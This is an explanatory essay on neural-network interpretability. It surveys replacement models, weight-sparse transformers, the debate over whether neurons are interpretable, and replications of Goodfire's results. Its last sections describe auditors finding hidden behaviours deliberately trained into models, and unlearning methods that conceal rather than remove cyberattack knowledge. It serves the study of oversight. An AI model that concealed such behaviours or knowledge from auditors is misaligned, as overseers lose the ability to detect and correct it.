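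Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs in every layer with a transcoder, which learns to predict each MLP's output from its input. Each learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features a reader has to follow. The researchers call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, their largest replacement had ten million features and chose the same next token as the original about half the time. TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks far more often, but they had only two answers to choose from, while a language model has tens of thousands.

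To explain a single output, the researchers made the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt. They fixed the attention patterns at the values the original had used, much as Golden did for his linear maps, and added a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder had missed. The match is exact only because of these corrections, which nobody can read.

The method can still reveal intermediate steps. When researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one group of learned features represented Texas and another represented the instruction to name a capital. Together, these features led the model to answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as a step, because the researchers made the change in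 the original model and not just in its replacement. In a companion paper, the team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### Training with most weights at zero

A developer can also try to prevent the tangle during training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has very few connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

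The researchers tested the models on simple tasks in the programming language Python. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still performed well, replacing each part's activity with its average value. The remaining parts form the circuit for that task. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron in the circuit detected quotation marks, and another told the two kinds apart. Attention in a later layer then found the opening mark and copied its kind to the end of the text. The model could do the task with these parts alone and failed when the researchers removed them.

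Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number by current standards. So making a model readable currently means giving up a great deal of ability for language, but not for loan records.

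Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts OpenAI's sparse models and many sparse autoencoders. It also has a section on ordinary MLP neurons, which most researchers had given up trying to read.

### The case that networks are "already clean"

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that giving up on neurons had been a mistake. He helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons and now thinks he and his colleagues misread them. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the dispute. Another example from InceptionV1 seemed to show the network storing information about cars across neurons for dogs. If so, later neurons should have combined those dog neurons to recover the information about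 cars, but he reports that none did.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the improved version, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, the smaller networks should instead have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

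These results are about images. For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the last group is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

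Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far down the list of weaker activations one looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata's tool also reported some unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only earlier words.

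Cammarata watched neurons develop during training, and this is his best reply to the objection that a sufficiently imaginative reader can find a connection between any two things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but the "diy" stage connects the other two. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation and thinks it accounts for most of the neurons that still look polysemantic. A blind test with several raters could show whether people who haven't seen the training history would also judge the patterns to be related.

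### What a neuron adds to the answer

A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated things because researchers are examining its inputs when they should be examining its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron made "John" a more likely answer. An automatically generated description of what activated the neuron did not mention the name.

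Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, since a neuron could still do different jobs at different times. But it is enough for someone who wants to know what a neuron is doing in a particular sentence.

The researchers also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which is consistent with the fact being spread across them. But most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons that are still interpretable.

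### Removing 92% of the activations

Goodfire's fuller data came out in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. The data come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which most neurons belong to groups called experts. For each token, a component called the router picks a few experts, and the others stay inactive.

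The researchers first tested how many of the chosen experts' neurons the model needs. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each token and measured the model's loss, which is the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The loss rose by 2.9%, and whether that is small depends on the comparison. If it started at 2.0, for example, it rose by 0.058. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5, so the rise undoes only 0.6% of the improvement over random guessing. But if even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.7, because nobody can fully predict what people write, the rise is nearly a fifth of the 0.3 gap between this model and a perfect one. Abilities that appear late in training might depend on differences of this size.

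The essay *Dmitry’s Koan* argues that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." At a low enough precision, one could claim to have explained a model with 80 billion parameters by counting which words tend to follow each sequence of three or four words, since these counts account for most of what the model predicts. But they would not explain how the model writes a computer program.

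### Predicting when a neuron will fire

Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. In one test, a language model read a description and had to distinguish random text from passages in which the neuron fired. It was right 95% of the time. In another, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a language model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. The researchers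 also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "places in the United States" would be enough to distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text, but not from passages about Utah. Accuracy of 95% also allows many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description are right for 95% of the passages in which it fires and 95% of the rest. Among 100,000 passages, these predictions would correctly identify 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but would wrongly include 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the predictions that the neuron fires would be right.

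Guessing the activations is a better test because the guesses must match how strongly the neuron activates on each word, and the test also measures the effect on the model. But it covers only one neuron at a time. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, errors could accumulate from layer to layer, as they may have in Anthropic's replacement model.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

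An explanation can look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scan had measured so many spots that chance alone made some seem to respond, and the analysis did not correct for this.

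In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several kinds of interpretability method can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These include sparse autoencoders and some methods that intervene in the network.

A neuron can appear to detect a topic purely by chance. Suppose an untrained network has 1.3 million neurons, and each responds to a random half of all passages. A researcher takes 15 passages, some of them about cooking, and searches for neurons that respond to the cooking passages and no others. Each neuron has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching, so about 40 will look like perfect cooking detectors. Testing them on 15 new passages would almost certainly eliminate all 40.

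Even in a random network, a description of a unit can correctly predict its responses to new passages. The network receives real words and passes on a jumbled version of them, so some of its units will respond reliably to "Colorado". A description of such a unit would be correct, but it would only reflect the text. To rule this out, a researcher can run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and see whether the trained one scores higher. A researcher can also compare neurons with random directions, each a random mixture of many neurons. If descriptions of the mixtures worked equally well, the results would be no reason to prefer neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis.

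Méloux and colleagues want researchers to go further and treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, giving a margin of error and naming an alternative explanation. For the Titanic neuron, one alternative might be that it detects any large ship. A researcher would then need to test the neuron on passages about other large ships, since both explanations predict that it responds to passages about the Titanic.

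Of the Goodfire results, the 95% accuracy is the most vulnerable to this problem, because descriptions of units in an untrained network might also distinguish those units' passages from random text. The 73% result is less vulnerable, because switching off a neuron in an untrained network does no damage that a description could repair.

### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* reports three replies to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture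 much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) summarises Nanda's view as being that the claim "stretches 'readable' too far".

All three replied before Goodfire published its second paper. Potts's first complaint is weaker now, because other people can repeat the experiments behind the November results. His second complaint and Hilton's still apply.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can name, while Hilton's figure is a share of all the model's inner workings, including how those jobs combine. In the little loan network, a bank could reasonably label unit A "spare income" and unit B "financial strain", and 100% of the units would then have an understandable job. Yet nobody could work out from the labels that the first applicant would lose five points for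 another $10,000 of debt and seven for the $10,000 after that. Working that out requires the weights and the way the units combine.

Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He doesn't regard the result as a full solution, and he agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### A smaller share, but more neurons

The 92.2% came from a single model, so inneratom-ai, a group that posts on the forum LessWrong, ran a similar test on 23 models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group measured how few of the most strongly activated neurons it could keep for each token without the loss rising by more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token. The table shows the smallest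 and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, with totals calculated from the other two rows.

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | about 37,000 | about 1,330,000 | × 36 |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | × 0.57 |
| Neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | × 20.5 |

The larger model looks cleaner by its share, which falls by almost half. But it has 36 times as many neurons, and 36 × 0.57 is about 20.5, so a reader who wanted to follow one token would have about 20 times as much to read. The same thing happened in the other dense families:

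| Family | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | × 100 | 14,000 to 286,000 | × 20.5 |
| Qwen3 | × 23 | 31,000 to 187,000 | × 6.1 |
| OLMo | × 7 | 45,000 to 105,000 | × 2.3 |
| Granite | × 4 | 121,000 to 170,000 | × 1.4 |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The number also varied a lot between families. The smallest Granite model, with two billion parameters, needed more neurons than an OLMo model with seven billion. Factors other than size therefore affect the number, and developers might be able to design models that need fewer neurons.

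These counts are probably too high. Keeping the strongest activations is a simple rule, and a better one might find a smaller set that works equally well. A reader with a specific question also doesn't need every neuron that helps predict the token. For example, neurons that make any city name more likely don't help explain why the model wrote "Austin" and not "Dallas". inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits of neurons can be both small and faithful for particular behaviours.

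The replication also qualifies the original figure of 7.8%, which excludes the neurons in the model's one shared expert. That expert is always active, and Goodfire had left it untouched. With its neurons included, the model kept about 18% of the neurons active for each token. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

Expert neurons may look selective partly because they only receive the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It also hasn't finished testing the 90% claim, so the replication so far covers how many neurons a model needs, but not how many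 of them people can understand.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, reading the 286,000 neurons behind a single token at one minute each would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The smallest Gemma model would take six weeks. Reading the hospital readmission model took 74 hours and covered every patient.

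The readmission model was also a sum, so a doctor could read one graph and know exactly what it added to the score. But a neuron's output goes to later neurons, and its effect on them depends on what else they receive. With 286,000 neurons, there are about 41 billion pairs. The neurons in most pairs probably have little to do with each other, but people struggle to relate more than about four variables at once. The 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread had already raised the question of how researchers could turn understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model.

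The neuron results are compatible with Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that nobody can condense a large model into a short account, but they are evidence against the separate claim that its parts have no meaning a person could recognise. Whether recognising the parts is enough depends on the purpose. Someone investigating one wrong answer may need only the few neurons that produced it, just as a person can settle one case in a large decision tree without reading its other branches. But ruling out dangerous behaviour requires considering even neurons that have never been involved in anything harmful.

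testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects along these lines. The post praises Goodfire's work but recalls that the field's original aim was to explain unexpected behaviour in large models and, if possible, to anticipate it. A description based on the texts a neuron has already seen may not cover a situation that nobody has tried. Goodfire's own results are most reliable for strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a rare use of a neuron at moderate strength could escape both the test and the description.

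### Letting AI agents read the neurons

AI agents can do all this reading instead of people. They already write the descriptions and can work through a million neurons in parallel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether this is useful in practice. A Claude agent, or a simpler search for similar descriptions, picked out neurons related to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

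Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In these tests, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. The auditor then has much less to do, because only the changes need to be understood. The comparison requires access to the original model, which a developer has but an outside critic may not.

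They also tested models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how it was hidden. Testing only the models' answers could have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

An agent's report is a post-hoc explanation, and the agent is itself a model that people cannot fully follow. The agent may also rely on details too subtle or too numerous for a person to use, as language models can in automated tests of simulatability. But a specific claim is easy to check. If an agent reports that 20 neurons make a model recommend one company's products, a person can switch those neurons off and see within a few minutes whether the recommendations stop, even though finding them among a million may have taken an enormous amount of reading.

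A report that the agent found nothing is much harder to check. There are no neurons to switch off, and the agent may have overlooked something or relied on a description that left out a rare use. In Qwen3-32B, it would also have had to make sense of the 65,000 or more poles that Cammarata's audit left unexplained. One partial check is to plant hidden behaviours in copies of the model and count how many the agent finds. Finding 19 of 20 would be good evidence that the agent can detect similar behaviours, but a behaviour that arises by itself in training may look quite different.
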